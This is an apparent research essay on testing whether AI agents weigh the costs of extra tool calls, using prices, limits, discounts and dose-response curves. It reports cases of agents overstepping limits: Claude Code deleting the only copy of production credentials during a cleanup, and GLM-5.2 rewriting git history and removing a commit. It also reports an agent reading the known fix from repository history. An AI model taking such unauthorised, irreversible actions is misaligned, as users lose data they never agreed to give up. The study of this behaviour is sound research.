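# Cost and budget manipulations as tests of whether AI agents weigh extra actions

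## Extra actions by AI agents and the rival explanations

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until it stops. Agents often do more than their task needs. For example, a research agent might look up a fact it has already found, or a coding agent might tidy a file that nobody mentioned. Researchers can investigate why by changing the cost of each action, keeping the task the same, and checking whether the agent takes fewer actions. To interpret such a cost manipulation, they need to know what makes an action extra and which explanations compete.

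### How an agent runs and who pays

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a short run in its documentation. A user asks the model to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first asks to run the test suite, and the surrounding software runs it and returns three failures. The model then opens the source file and the test file, edits the source, and runs the tests again, and they all pass. It writes a one-sentence report and requests no further action, which ends the run. Each of the model's five requests is a tool call, meaning an action that an agent takes through software, such as a search, a file edit or a command.

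The run ends when the model replies without calling a tool, and the model gets no outside signal that the work is done. Anthropic warns that a run can take a long time if the request is open-ended ("improve this codebase"). Developers can cap the number of turns or the dollars spent, but both caps are optional.

Models read and write text in tokens, pieces of roughly four characters, and providers usually charge by the token. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, appends every tool result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model for its next decision. An early search therefore still adds to the bill twenty turns later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cached input tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* page and OpenAI's price list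 both add one cent per web search. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens, so at Fable 5.2's rates, opening one unnecessarily costs about two cents at first and a twentieth of a cent on each later turn, when it is cached.

Bai, Huang and colleagues point out in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) that the customer pays all of this, even when the task fails. None of the cost falls on the model, and the components that Bolin lists for the Codex prompt do not include a running total of it. Unless the prompt states a price or training has built in some reluctance to spend, the agent has no reason to treat an extra action as costly.

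The small costs of extra actions add up. Bai and colleagues had eight models attempt each of 500 real software issues four times. On average, the most expensive run on an issue cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases thirty times as much. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the models repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

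### What makes an action extra

An extra action is one that the assigned task did not need, given what the agent could know when it acted. Suppose an agent has to find a set of keys and opens two empty drawers before it finds them in the third. Those first two searches were not extra actions, because the agent had no way of knowing the drawers were empty, and an agent that opened the third drawer first would have been lucky.

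In *LAMB*, a paper on memory for agents with long tasks, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) call an action redundant if it reveals no new information, causes no change that matters to the task, and satisfies no precondition for a later step. They judge this "only from information available before execution", so exploring an unchecked place is not redundant even if a shorter route turns out to have existed. Repetition alone does not make an action redundant either. An agent often needs to look again after something has changed, or to try a locked door again once it has the key. But trying the door again without the key is redundant, as is searching more cupboards after finding the object.

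Several other measures rely on hindsight. The judge model in *ET-Agent* (2026) sees the correct answer and the whole run, and it may mark a call as redundant because later reasoning never used the result. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also gave its judge both, and the judge marked 61.0% of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's calls as removable. *ToolGate* (2026) made an agent that works with images commit to a provisional answer before and after each tool call, and 78.3% of the calls left that answer unchanged.

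These figures are useful for estimating waste, but they are weak evidence about an agent's reasons, because a check that confirms an answer looks useless afterwards even if it was worth making. Even by Ding and colleagues' standard, 35.55% of the actions of an untuned Qwen3-8B model in a text-based science simulation were redundant.

A second search made after the answer is already visible is extra if the first result settles the question. In one run that Ye and colleagues describe, a model found the trial it was looking for with its first search, opened the page with its second call, and then searched for the same identifier seven more times. But if the first source was doubtful, a second search can resolve an uncertainty that matters, so it isn't extra. Whether a search is extra depends on how much confidence the task requires, which users seldom state.

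Running tests before submitting code is not an extra action, because the agent cannot know whether its edit works, and a failure would change what it does next. A measure based on hindsight would wrongly count the run as extra whenever the tests passed. Running the same tests again with nothing changed is extra, unless those tests sometimes fail at random.

An unrequested refactor, in which the agent rewrites working code to make it tidier, is usually extra because it doesn't help fulfill the request. It isn't extra if the agent has to restructure the surrounding code to fix the bug. Deleting an unrelated file is extra on almost any reading, but "extra" seems too mild a word because the user may have permanently lost something.

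Overreach is an extra action that goes beyond what the user authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of such behaviour, describes a casual request to clean up a directory of five files. Two were trash, and another was the only copy of a set of production credentials. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, deleted all five. Qu and colleagues treat this as a failure of authorisation, not of capability. They call an action overeager if the user did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads a sensitive location. This definition is slightly wider than overreach because it also covers unauthorised actions that the task needed.

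The second search is extra but well within bounds. The refactor was authorised if the user asked for a better codebase, but probably not if they asked for a fix to one failing test. The number of tokens an action uses is a poor guide to whether it is extra or authorised. Deleting the credentials took one short command, which used far fewer tokens than most harmless searches do.

### Four explanations

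The agent may judge that the action is worth taking. Weighing here means taking an action only when its expected benefit exceeds its cost. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) compares the cost of more exploration with the expected value of more information. An agent that weighs runs a second search because the first result might be wrong. Ye and colleagues suggest that this behavior could come from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that rewards only the correctness of the final answer. Extra exploration is then rational, since it sometimes helps and is never penalized.

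The same training could just as well leave a habit, an action that the situation triggers regardless of its current cost or benefit. A coding agent that reran the tests after every edit in thousands of rewarded training runs might rerun them after correcting a typo in a comment, without estimating what it could learn. Some findings tend to support this explanation. Ye and colleagues found removable calls in 85.7% of runs by a 9-billion-parameter model and 80.2% of runs by one three times the size, and they attribute the similarity more to the training objective than to either model's competence. Bai and colleagues found that the models' ranking by token use stayed much the same on issues that every model solved and on issues that none did, which they interpret as a behavioural tendency of each model. Neither result rules out weighing, because models could weigh carefully and still differ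 in how much they value being right.

A third possibility is that the agent reads its prompt as a request for thoroughness. "Make sure it works" invites extra tests, and the user may well have wanted them. Users also do not write most of what the model reads. In Codex, according to Bolin, standing instructions and tool descriptions come before the user's message, so an agent could be following an instruction that the user never saw. If so, some apparently extra actions were part of the task as the agent understood it. There is little evidence on this. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) calls the effect of a task's description on token spend largely unmeasured. Its own experiment varied the description of coding tasks, from raw output of failing tests to text that gives the fix. Repeated runs of an identical description differed by a factor of about 1.34, and no wording changed that spread.

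Finally, the agent may be unable to tell that the task is finished. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop software for blind users, an agent created the new Excel sheet that the user had asked for, failed to signal that it was done, and went on creating sheets. Models seem to differ widely in how often they fail to report that they are done. In the simulated physical tasks of *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes and never reported it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal without reporting it in four episodes.

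Poor memory can produce something similar. Ding and colleagues found that one agent with a summarised text memory spent 20.06% of its actions in a household simulation on failed retries. They blame summaries that record an attempt but omit that it failed, or why. Such an agent could be weighing its actions sensibly but from false beliefs, so this explanation is not sharply separate from weighing. Under Ding and colleagues' test, its actions would still be redundant, because the agent had already seen the evidence it then lost.

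### Why a count cannot decide among them

An agent might run a test suite, see every test pass, and immediately run it again. It may have estimated a 1% chance that the first result was a fluke, or it may run tests twice after every edit. Its instructions may have required it to verify everything, or it may no longer have the first result in memory. The log would contain one extra call in every case, so collecting a thousand more logs would give a more precise count of extra calls without identifying their cause.

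Researchers sometimes infer the cause of an extra action from the behaviour alone. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which presents a method for classifying agent failures, labels any activity after the final answer a "termination miss" and takes it to show that the agent failed to recognise that the task was complete. That may often be correct, but the rule would also flag an agent that was double-checking its answer or one that always finishes with a clean-up step. *Done, But Not Sure* is more careful about a related case, in which some agents report success after making no progress. It acknowledges that behaviour alone cannot show whether such an agent has misjudged the state of the task or reports success as its default way to exit.

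Why an agent takes extra actions matters to the debate over instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different goals would seek the same means, such as resources. The thesis is about agents that choose means because they help achieve a goal, so extra actions that an agent has weighed bear on it in a way that extra actions from habit or a misread prompt do not.

Weighing is especially hard to detect in ordinary runs because action there looks free. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it, a result that Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces back to earlier work. The expected gain from looking before choosing is

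$$V = \mathbb{E}_e\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid e]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)] \ge 0$$

where $U(a)$ is the value of choosing answer $a$ and $e$ is whatever the search might return. The first term is the expected value of looking and then choosing; the second is the expected value of choosing now. The agent can always keep its original choice after looking, so looking cannot lower the expected value, and it raises it whenever the evidence might change the choice. If the search costs $c$, it is worth making only when $V > c$.

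The proof assumes an ideal reasoner, which language models are not. More text in the prompt may distract them, which would fit Bai and colleagues' finding that the most expensive runs were no more accurate. The proof also covers only gathering evidence. A refactor or a deletion changes the world and can do harm, so its expected benefit is not guaranteed to be positive. Still, if an agent sees no cost or risk in a change, a tiny expected benefit is enough to justify it.

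Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and an agent is 97% sure of its answer. Suppose also that another search would correct a wrong answer one time in three and would never mislead the agent. That search is worth 0.03 × 1/3 = 0.01. If it finds no error, the agent's doubt falls to about 2%, and a further search of the same quality is worth about 0.007. The value keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so an agent with free searches has no reason to stop. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about buyers of information, who will want to inspect more and more if inspection is free.

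When each search costs 0.008, the same agent searches once more and then stops. At 0.02, it does not make the extra search. An agent that searches from habit keeps searching at either cost. Varying the cost helps distinguish the two agents, which could produce identical logs if searches were free.

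## Limits, prices, penalties and time as different kinds of cost

A price on each search, like the price of 0.008 that made the agent stop after one more search, is the simplest cost to reason about. Experimenters and developers also use limits, discounts, penalties and charges for time, some of which add no cost to many extra actions.

| Manipulation | What one more action costs |
|---|---|
| Price per action | A fixed amount |
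| Discount on the final reward | A share of the reward the agent expects |
| Penalty for unneeded actions | A fixed amount if the action is unneeded, otherwise nothing |
| Disclosed hard limit | The best later action it displaces, if any |
| Hidden hard limit | The same, but the agent cannot know it |
| Running display of what remains | The same, if the agent treats the budget as binding |
| Charge for elapsed time | The rate multiplied by the action's duration |

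### Prices, discounts and penalties

The rule for a priced search applies to any extra action. An action with expected gain $g$ and price $c$ is worth taking only if $g > c$, with both in the same unit, such as points on a score. The price may instead come out of a budget, as in *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), which gives each task a stated budget and priced actions. If unspent money is worth nothing, the agent loses nothing by spending it until the budget is close to running out, so the price works like a limit.

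Training that rewards only the final answer deducts nothing for extra actions. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) tracked models through such training and found that Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 turns with tool calls to 6.8. The rise could have happened because the model weighed each extra call and had no reason to avoid it, or because training made calling tools a habit.

A discount multiplies the final reward by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 for each action, as *Calibrate-Then-Act* does for each check. Suppose the agent's chance of success is $p$ now and would be $p'$ after one more check. The check is worth making only if $\gamma p' > p$, which rearranges to

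$$p' - p > (1-\gamma)\,p'$$

The left side is the gain from a check and the right side is its effective price, which grows with the chance of success. With a discount factor of 0.9, a check that raises the chance from 10% to 12% gains 0.02 and loses 0.012 to the discount, so it is worth making. A check that raises it from 90% to 92% gains the same 0.02 but loses 0.092, so it isn't. A discount therefore discourages checks most when an agent is already nearly sure of success, which is when another check is most likely to be extra. It hardly restrains a failing agent, which has little expected reward to lose.

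Some training schemes penalize only unnecessary actions. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a tool call counts as necessary if a competent model could not answer the question correctly without that tool. A judge model labels each call, and only the unnecessary ones reduce the reward. The judge receives the question, the tool and the input to the call, so it does not rely on hindsight. But it doesn't receive the earlier calls, so it cannot distinguish a first search from an exact repeat.

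*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) instead penalizes only the calls above an allowance. A task whose reference solution uses four calls has an allowance of six, so two extra calls carry no penalty. The paper argues that penalizing every call beyond the reference solution would punish legitimate exploration on complex tasks.

Penalties like these may well make agents more efficient, but they are hard to use as tests of whether agents weigh extra actions, because a model could learn which kinds of call lose points and avoid them without comparing a call's benefit with its penalty.

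### The implicit price of a limit

A hard limit puts no charge on any single action, but it can still make one costly. Let $V_k$ be the most that the agent can expect to gain from its other possible actions with $k$ calls left. An extra action uses up one call, so it is worth taking only if $g + V_{k-1} > V_k$, or

$$g > V_k - V_{k-1}$$

The right side is the implicit price, which economists call a shadow price. It equals the value of the best later action the agent would have to give up, so it is zero if the agent would have calls left over anyway.

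If an agent has a limit of 10 calls and a task that needs 4 and is worth 1 when finished, it can make six extra searches and still finish. Each of those searches is worth making even if it adds only 0.0001. A seventh extra search made before the task is finished would leave too few calls to finish it, so its implicit price is 1, the value of the whole task.

Now suppose the task needs 12 calls, each contributing a twelfth of the value. The agent can complete at most ten steps, so every extra search displaces a step worth about 0.083, and the search worth 0.01 is no longer worth making. But if the task is worth nothing unless all 12 steps are done, the agent earns nothing with ten calls. An extra search then displaces nothing of value, so the implicit price falls back to zero.

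Agents seldom know in advance how many calls a task needs. Suppose the limit is ten calls and an agent thinks there is a 5% chance that the task will need all ten. An extra call at the start then carries a 5% risk of leaving too few calls to finish. If the task is done after four calls, that risk is gone. An agent that weighs extra calls against their cost might therefore save calls early in a run and use them freely at the end. If it makes just as many extra calls under a loose limit as under no limit, that isn't evidence that it fails to weigh them.

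Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, prove that under certain regularity conditions, the system that is best at a given set of prices is also the cheapest system that satisfies some set of limits, and that the reverse also holds. Their limits apply to averages over many queries, such as the average delay or the error rate, whereas a cap applies to each run. No single price could replace the cap of 10 calls in the example, because it implies a price of zero on one task and 0.083 on another.

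### Hidden limits, disclosed limits and countdowns

Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of a limit from the effect of knowing about it in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* They tested coding agents with the same token budget under several conditions. In one, the software enforced the budget and the prompt did not mention it. In another, the software enforced the budget and the prompt stated the total. In a third, the prompt stated the budget but the software did not enforce it. In a fourth, the software enforced the budget, and the prompt included an unrelated sentence about the task being part of a batch.

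A hidden limit has an implicit price like any other limit, but an agent that has never met the limit cannot take it into account. The agent may make fewer extra calls only because the run ended before it could make more. A lower count under a hidden limit is therefore not evidence of the agent's reasons. Training under the same limit could change this, since the agent might learn roughly when runs end.

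An agent can weigh extra actions against a disclosed limit if it can track what it has spent and estimate what it still needs. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability budget awareness, and distinguishes the tokens a model uses from the money, time and stock that its actions commit. With a running display, the agent doesn't have to count past spending, but it still has to forecast what it will need. Nabi and colleagues also tested a running display, using a message on every turn that gave the number of tokens remaining.

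Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a commercial version, a token countdown that only the model sees. The budget is advisory, so exceeding it does not stop the run. The countdown counts each token once, whereas the customer pays again for earlier text on every turn. An early search and a late one of the same length therefore reduce the countdown equally, even though they can add different amounts to the bill.

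Anthropic warns that if the budget is clearly too small, the model may decline the task, reduce its scope or stop early with a partial result. In the 12-call example, declining could be sensible if calls cost money and an unfinished task is worth nothing. It could also be a learned reaction to small numbers, and a refusal alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### Charges for time

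If time costs $w$ per second and an action takes $d$ seconds, the action is worth taking only if $g > wd$. In an agent's run, part of that time goes on generating text and part on waiting for tools. *Timely Machine* (2026) writes the total as

$$t_{\text{all}} = \sum_i t_{\text{gen}}^{(i)} + \sum_i t_{\text{tool}}^{(i)}$$

where $i$ numbers the steps. A one-line command that starts an hour of tests uses few tokens and a great deal of time, so a charge for time can discourage actions that a charge for tokens would barely touch.

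Time is harder for a model to weigh than tokens. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a model processes tokens but cannot directly perceive how long they take. The duration depends on hardware, network delays and how many requests the provider is handling at once, none of which appears in the prompt. *AgentTime* (2026) cites an earlier study, TicToc, in which agents failed to account for the age of their information even when they had timestamps.

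A time budget is not always a cost. *AgentTime* tests whether agents work for as long as the user asks, and *Timely Machine* reports rewarding models for using the whole budget. Under such a reward, stopping early lowers the reward, and an extra check can be a good way to use the remaining time.

Zellinger and Thomson put money, delay and mistakes into one reward:

$$r = -\left(C + \lambda_L L + \lambda_E \mathbf{1}_E\right)$$

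Here $C$ is the dollar cost of the answer, $L$ is the delay, and $\mathbf{1}_E$ is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. The price $\lambda_L$ is what the user would pay to avoid a second of delay, and $\lambda_E$ is what the user would pay to avoid an error.

They suggest that a mistake in a hospital's medical notes might cost over $100, and a minute's delay perhaps one dollar. A one-minute check that lowers the chance of a mistake by two percentage points would then save at least two dollars for one dollar of delay, so it is worth making. In an online shop's search box, they suggest, a mistake might cost only one dollar. The same check would save two cents, and most customers would leave before it finished.

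### Real, scored and mentioned costs

A cost is real if somebody loses money, time or something else of value. It is scored if it lowers the number a developer uses to train or evaluate the agent. It is merely mentioned if the prompt states it but incurring it has no consequence, like the unenforced budget in Nabi and colleagues' experiment. A real cost can also be stated in the prompt or included in the score.

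Real costs often don't affect the agent's decisions. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a dollar cap that the platform checks before each request to the model. A session with a cap of 50 cents might pause at 53 cents, because the last request is allowed to finish. In an OpenAI example, a customer-service query has a budget of two cents. The first reply costs one cent and another could cost up to 1.46 cents, so the application stops. In both cases, software outside the model checks the cost against the budget, so the work can stop without the agent weighing the cost.

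A cost deducted from the score during training changes the model's later behaviour whether or not any prompt mentions it. When a finished model is tested, the deduction can affect the run only if the agent knows about it. If the experimenter calculates it afterwards without telling the agent, it only measures waste.

Prices and penalties may not influence a model, since it owns no money and loses nothing when its score falls. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, offered 23 models payment for correct answers on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, and detected no effect. This is only modest evidence that payment doesn't affect models, because they scored 90% or more on four of the eight without an offer, which left little room to improve on those tasks.

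Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when good work would bring about an outcome they had ranked highly, such as saving lives in a particular country. They told seven models that a sponsor would fund the outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges preferred work done for a highly ranked outcome to work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. Work that models did after simply being urged to do well won 76.8% of comparisons. But when winning would fund something harmful, the models did worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no cause attached.

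The usual reply is that the cost does not have to fall on the model. A purchasing officer spends an employer's money and can still refuse to overpay, because saving money is part of the job. Similarly, an agent can compare what a search is worth to the user with what the user pays for it. Zellinger and Thomson define their prices by what the user would pay. An experimenter can also build the cost into the goal, for example by asking the agent for the highest score after deductions.

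This reply seems right about what weighing requires. Whether current models treat a user's costs this way has to be tested, and Zhou and Ackerman's results are a reason not to assume that they do. But their incentives were separate from the task, whereas a deduction from the task's own score changes what counts as doing the task well. The large effect of exhortation raises a different problem, since a model may cut back because a price sounds like a request for restraint.

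Agents that own money would be a clearer case. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes agents that hold funds, buy their own computing and must earn at least as much as they spend. A wasted search would leave such an agent with less money to keep running.

### Why an effort setting is not a cost

Many providers let users choose a model's effort level, from "low" to "max". At lower effort, Claude models think less and make fewer tool calls. The setting changes how much work the agent is inclined to do, as when a manager asks for a quick draft instead of a thorough one. Anthropic's *Effort* calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The drop in tool calls is not a response to higher costs, since a web search costs one cent at every setting.

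Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, measured how effort settings affect eight models on four benchmarks. To avoid confusing waste with useful extra work, they compared costs on tasks that a model had solved at every setting. The highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On a set of software issues, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost rose from 27 cents at low effort to $1.24 at "xhigh", and its average run grew from 14.7 model calls to 28.4. They conclude that effort acts more like a fixed multiplier on computation than a budget that the model fits to the task.

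Some of the additional work was checking. On command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest settings, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. Other additional work was unhelpful or harmful. When asked to clean up a code repository, GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort, but at maximum effort it rewrote the repository's history and removed a commit it should have kept.

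The software figures come from only 44 issues, which each model ran once per setting, and the repositories' history could reveal the correct fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of issues at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh, so part of the difference between these settings may come from looking for an existing answer.

Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money. With no reasoning, GPT-5.6-luna made more model calls, averaging 21.5 compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. An experiment that charges for only one kind of work could have the same problem if the agent shifts to work that is still free.

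Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, found much smaller effects. They gave six kinds of reasoning problem to two open OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, at three effort levels. On arithmetic, the models used about as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low. Effort made more difference on some longer problems, but the effect was still small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang interpret effort as an upper limit on reasoning, and suggest that training has already fixed how much the model reasons about each problem.

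The two studies probably disagree because they tested different things. Hu and Wang's models answered short questions without tools, and a simple sum leaves little extra work to do. Sun and colleagues' agents could always run another command or check another file. Developers also implement effort settings in different ways, so a setting may act as a ceiling in one model and a multiplier in another.

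Some of those methods blur the line between effort and cost. According to Sun and colleagues, Inkling's developer trained it with a per-token charge tied to the effort level, and Kimi K3's developer penalised runs that exceeded the problem's token budget. For Inkling, "low effort" may mean "act as you did when tokens were expensive". The charge counted in the model's score during training. When a user later selects low effort, the model applies what it learned, but the current price of a token does not change.

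An experiment that varies a price therefore has to keep the effort setting fixed. Otherwise a drop in extra actions could come from the setting rather than the price.

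## How behaviour should change as cost rises

An agent that weighs its actions should respond to the size of a cost, not just its presence. Researchers can test this by setting the cost at several levels and plotting the rate of extra actions at each. The result is a response curve, like the dose-response curve in medicine.

### Why several doses are better than one

Epidemiologists use dose-response curves to help judge whether one thing causes another. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill explained why in his 1965 lecture *The Environment and Disease*, using yearly death rates from lung cancer among doctors. The rate was 0.07 per 1,000 for non-smokers, 0.57 for those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15 to 24, and 2.27 for 25 or more. He thought this gradient added a great deal to the simpler finding that smokers die of lung cancer more often than non-smokers.

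Smokers and non-smokers differ in many ways, so a single difference in their death rates has many possible explanations. A rival cause would have to increase with the number of cigarettes smoked to also explain why death rates rise with that number. Hill argued that anything so closely linked to the amount of smoking should be easy to detect.

Bradford Hill did not treat a gradient as proof. He said that if light smokers had died more often than heavy smokers, the case would have been weaker but not necessarily lost, because a more complicated relationship might have explained the pattern. He listed nine considerations and thought none was decisive or indispensable. Many later readers treated the list as a checklist anyway. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* argues that some of the nine can be of little help. A gradient can mislead if something else rises with the dose, as lack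 of exercise might rise with smoking. Some real causes also show no gradient, because they have their full effect as soon as the dose passes a threshold.

An experimenter who assigns prices at random has less need for a gradient across several prices to establish cause. If agents check their answers less often when the prompt states a price, something about that statement made the difference. But agents might respond only to the mention of a cost, taking it as a request for restraint (hint-following), and not to its size. Comparing several prices isolates the effect of size, because every prompt mentions a cost and only the amount differs.

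### The curve for an agent that weighs

Suppose an agent faces 100 tasks, each with one optional check, and a correct answer is worth 100 points. On 40 tasks, the check adds nothing to the chance of a correct answer. It adds 5 percentage points on 30 tasks, 15 on 20 tasks and 40 on 10 tasks. Suppose also that the agent can tell which kind of task it is facing. A check is then worth 0, 5, 15 or 40 points, and an agent that weighs makes it only if the price is lower than that. The number of checks at price $c$ is

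$$N(c) = \#\{\,i : v\,\Delta p_i > c\,\}$$

where $v$ is the value of a correct answer, $\Delta p_i$ is the amount by which the check raises the chance of a correct answer on task $i$, and $\#$ counts the tasks that meet the condition. Raising the price can only remove tasks from this count, so the curve never rises.

| Price of a check | Weigher | Fixed habit | Hint-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 60 to 100 | 100 | 100 |
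| 1 point | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| 10 points | 30 | 100 | 60 |
| 20 points | 10 | 100 | 60 |
| 50 points | 0 | 100 | 60 |

When checks are free, the weigher has no reason to make or avoid the 40 worthless ones, so it could make anywhere from 60 to 100. The hint-follower's 60 is arbitrary. Another hint-follower might drop to 80 or 30, but it would make about the same number of checks at every stated price.

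An experiment that compared only "no price" with "1 point" could find that the weigher and the hint-follower both went from 100 checks to 60. At 10 points per check, the two behave differently. The habitual checker also loses points at that price, because its 100 checks gain 850 points and cost 1,000, while the weigher's 30 checks gain 700 and cost 300.

The weigher's curve drops in steps at prices of 5, 15 and 40. With many tasks of slightly different value, it would slope smoothly. The slope therefore depends on the tasks as well as the agent. If most checks were worth 60 points, even a careful weigher would have a nearly flat curve over this range of prices, so a steeper curve does not mean that an agent weighs better.

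To predict the curve for real tasks, researchers need to know how much each check helps. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, estimated this for web searches and calculators. They gave seven models the same tasks with the tool switched off and with the tool required, and took the difference in score as the tool's benefit. They then let each model choose whether to use the tool. The benefit estimates can also predict behaviour under a limit on calls, because the agent should use its calls on the tasks with the largest gains. If the agent could see all 100 tasks in advance, it should make the same ten checks under a limit of ten as it would at a price of 20 points per check.

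An agent that makes fewer checks as the price rises isn't necessarily weighing the price against the benefit. It might have learned to do less whenever it sees a larger number. Changing the value of a correct answer would help distinguish these two explanations. If a correct answer were worth 200 points instead of 100, every check would be worth twice as much, and at a price of 20, an agent that weighs price against benefit would make 30 checks instead of 10. An agent that reacted only to the price would make the same number of checks in both cases.

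Researchers could also multiply every point value in the example by ten, so that a correct answer would be worth 1,000 points and the prices would be 10, 100, 200 and 500. The trade-off would be the same, so the weigher would again make 60, 30, 10 and 0 checks. An agent that reacted only to the size of the prices would probably make fewer checks than before.

### Steps, reversals and shallow slopes

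Some agents may behave the same way until the cost reaches a certain level, then change abruptly. A weigher does this when every task is alike, since every check stops being worthwhile at the same price. But an abrupt change can also occur when the price exceeds the agent's budget. Suppose each task has a budget of 30 points, and unspent points are worth nothing. An agent can then check every time at prices of 1, 10 and 20, but cannot check at all at 50. A weigher and a habitual checker could both behave this way, so an abrupt change when the price exceeds the budget is not evidence that the agent compared the price with the benefit.

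In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) found that models responded to increasing pain in different ways in a one-move game. They told nine models to get as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3. Choosing 3 earned the most points but also brought a momentary "pain", which the prompt rated from 1 to 10. With no pain attached, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly kept choosing 3 when the pain was low, and switched to another number once the pain passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 put avoiding pain ahead of points, however intense it was.

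If Keeling and colleagues had tested only no pain and the worst pain, all five models would have looked alike. The pattern in Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 fits a hint-follower, but it also fits a weigher that considers even the mildest pain worse than losing a point. Only an even milder penalty or a larger reward could separate the two explanations. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and a described feeling is not the cost of an action, so the results are better for illustrating how behaviour could change as cost rises than for predicting what a current agent would do.

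An agent may also choose an action more often as its cost rises. When Keeling and colleagues described the pain in words instead of numbers, Command R+ avoided choosing 3 at high levels of pain but went back to it at the highest level, "excruciating". With prices, a reversal can have a more ordinary cause, because a higher price may suggest a greater benefit. An agent that reads "this search costs 50 points" may infer that the search uses a better database. If its estimate of the benefit rises faster than the price, it can weigh the two correctly and still search more.

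Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, demonstrated this kind of inference in simulated shopping. They asked GPT-4o mini whether a customer would buy each of 40 grocery products, at prices from zero to twice the normal one. Human respondents bought less as the price rose, but the model's purchases first rose and then fell. When asked to fill in missing details, the model gave higher past prices and higher prices for competing products when the stated price was higher, although the experimenters had changed only the stated price.

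Adding those details to the prompt caused another problem. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a competing product, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. An abrupt change in behaviour as cost rises may therefore appear because the prompt included a number to compare the cost with.

Models choosing hotels show a similar range of responses to price. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, had 28 models choose between real New York hotels at varying prices. In some models, such as GPT-5.4, preference for a hotel fell steadily as its price rose. Llama 3.2 3B was indifferent to price up to about $200 a night and then increasingly avoided more expensive rooms. GPT-5.4 Nano preferred rooms priced slightly above the cheapest, perhaps because it took a very low price as a sign of poor quality. Five models chose the first hotel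 listed in at least 88% of cases, as an agent with a fixed habit would. These prices were for purchases, though, and a model that shops carefully might still be careless about the cost of its own searches.

Random choice makes a curve shallower. A common way to model it is to let the probability of a check rise gradually with its net benefit:

$$P(\text{check}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(g-c)/\tau}}$$

Here $g$ is the value of the check, $c$ is its price, and $\tau$ measures how erratic the agent's choices are. When $\tau$ is close to zero, the agent almost always makes the better choice. With $\tau$ at 20 points, it would make on average about 58, 48, 36 and 13 checks at the four prices in the example, instead of 60, 30, 10 and 0. With $\tau$ at 200 points, the average would fall only from 51 checks at the lowest price to 45 at the highest. Such an agent still responds to price, but an experiment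 would need many runs to detect the response.

Kireyev faced this problem when comparing models. Erratic choices make a model appear insensitive to both price and quality, so he used the ratio of the two sensitivities, which cancels this effect. For priced checks, one could similarly compare the agent's sensitivity to the check's price with its sensitivity to the check's value.

Misjudged benefits can make the curve steeper or flatter. The 100 checks in the example are worth 8.5 points on average. An agent that weighs costs and benefits, but knows only this average and can't tell the tasks apart, would make all 100 checks at a price of 1 and none at 10. One that wrongly believed every check was worth 60 points would make all 100 at every price in the table, just as an agent acting from habit would. A price of 70 would distinguish these two. A devaluation test, which removes the benefit of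 an action instead of raising its cost, might also do so.

Such errors seem to be common. Wu and colleagues asked models to describe people, places and other entities, with web search available. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching and 0.86 when it had to search every time. It would have scored 0.94 by searching only where that helped, which was on 39% of the questions. When it could choose whether to search, it did so on 32% of the questions and scored 0.85. It searched nearly as often as it should have, but seemingly on the wrong questions. The 0.94 is somewhat inflated, because it comes from choosing the better of two answers after both were scored.

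### What a flat curve leaves open

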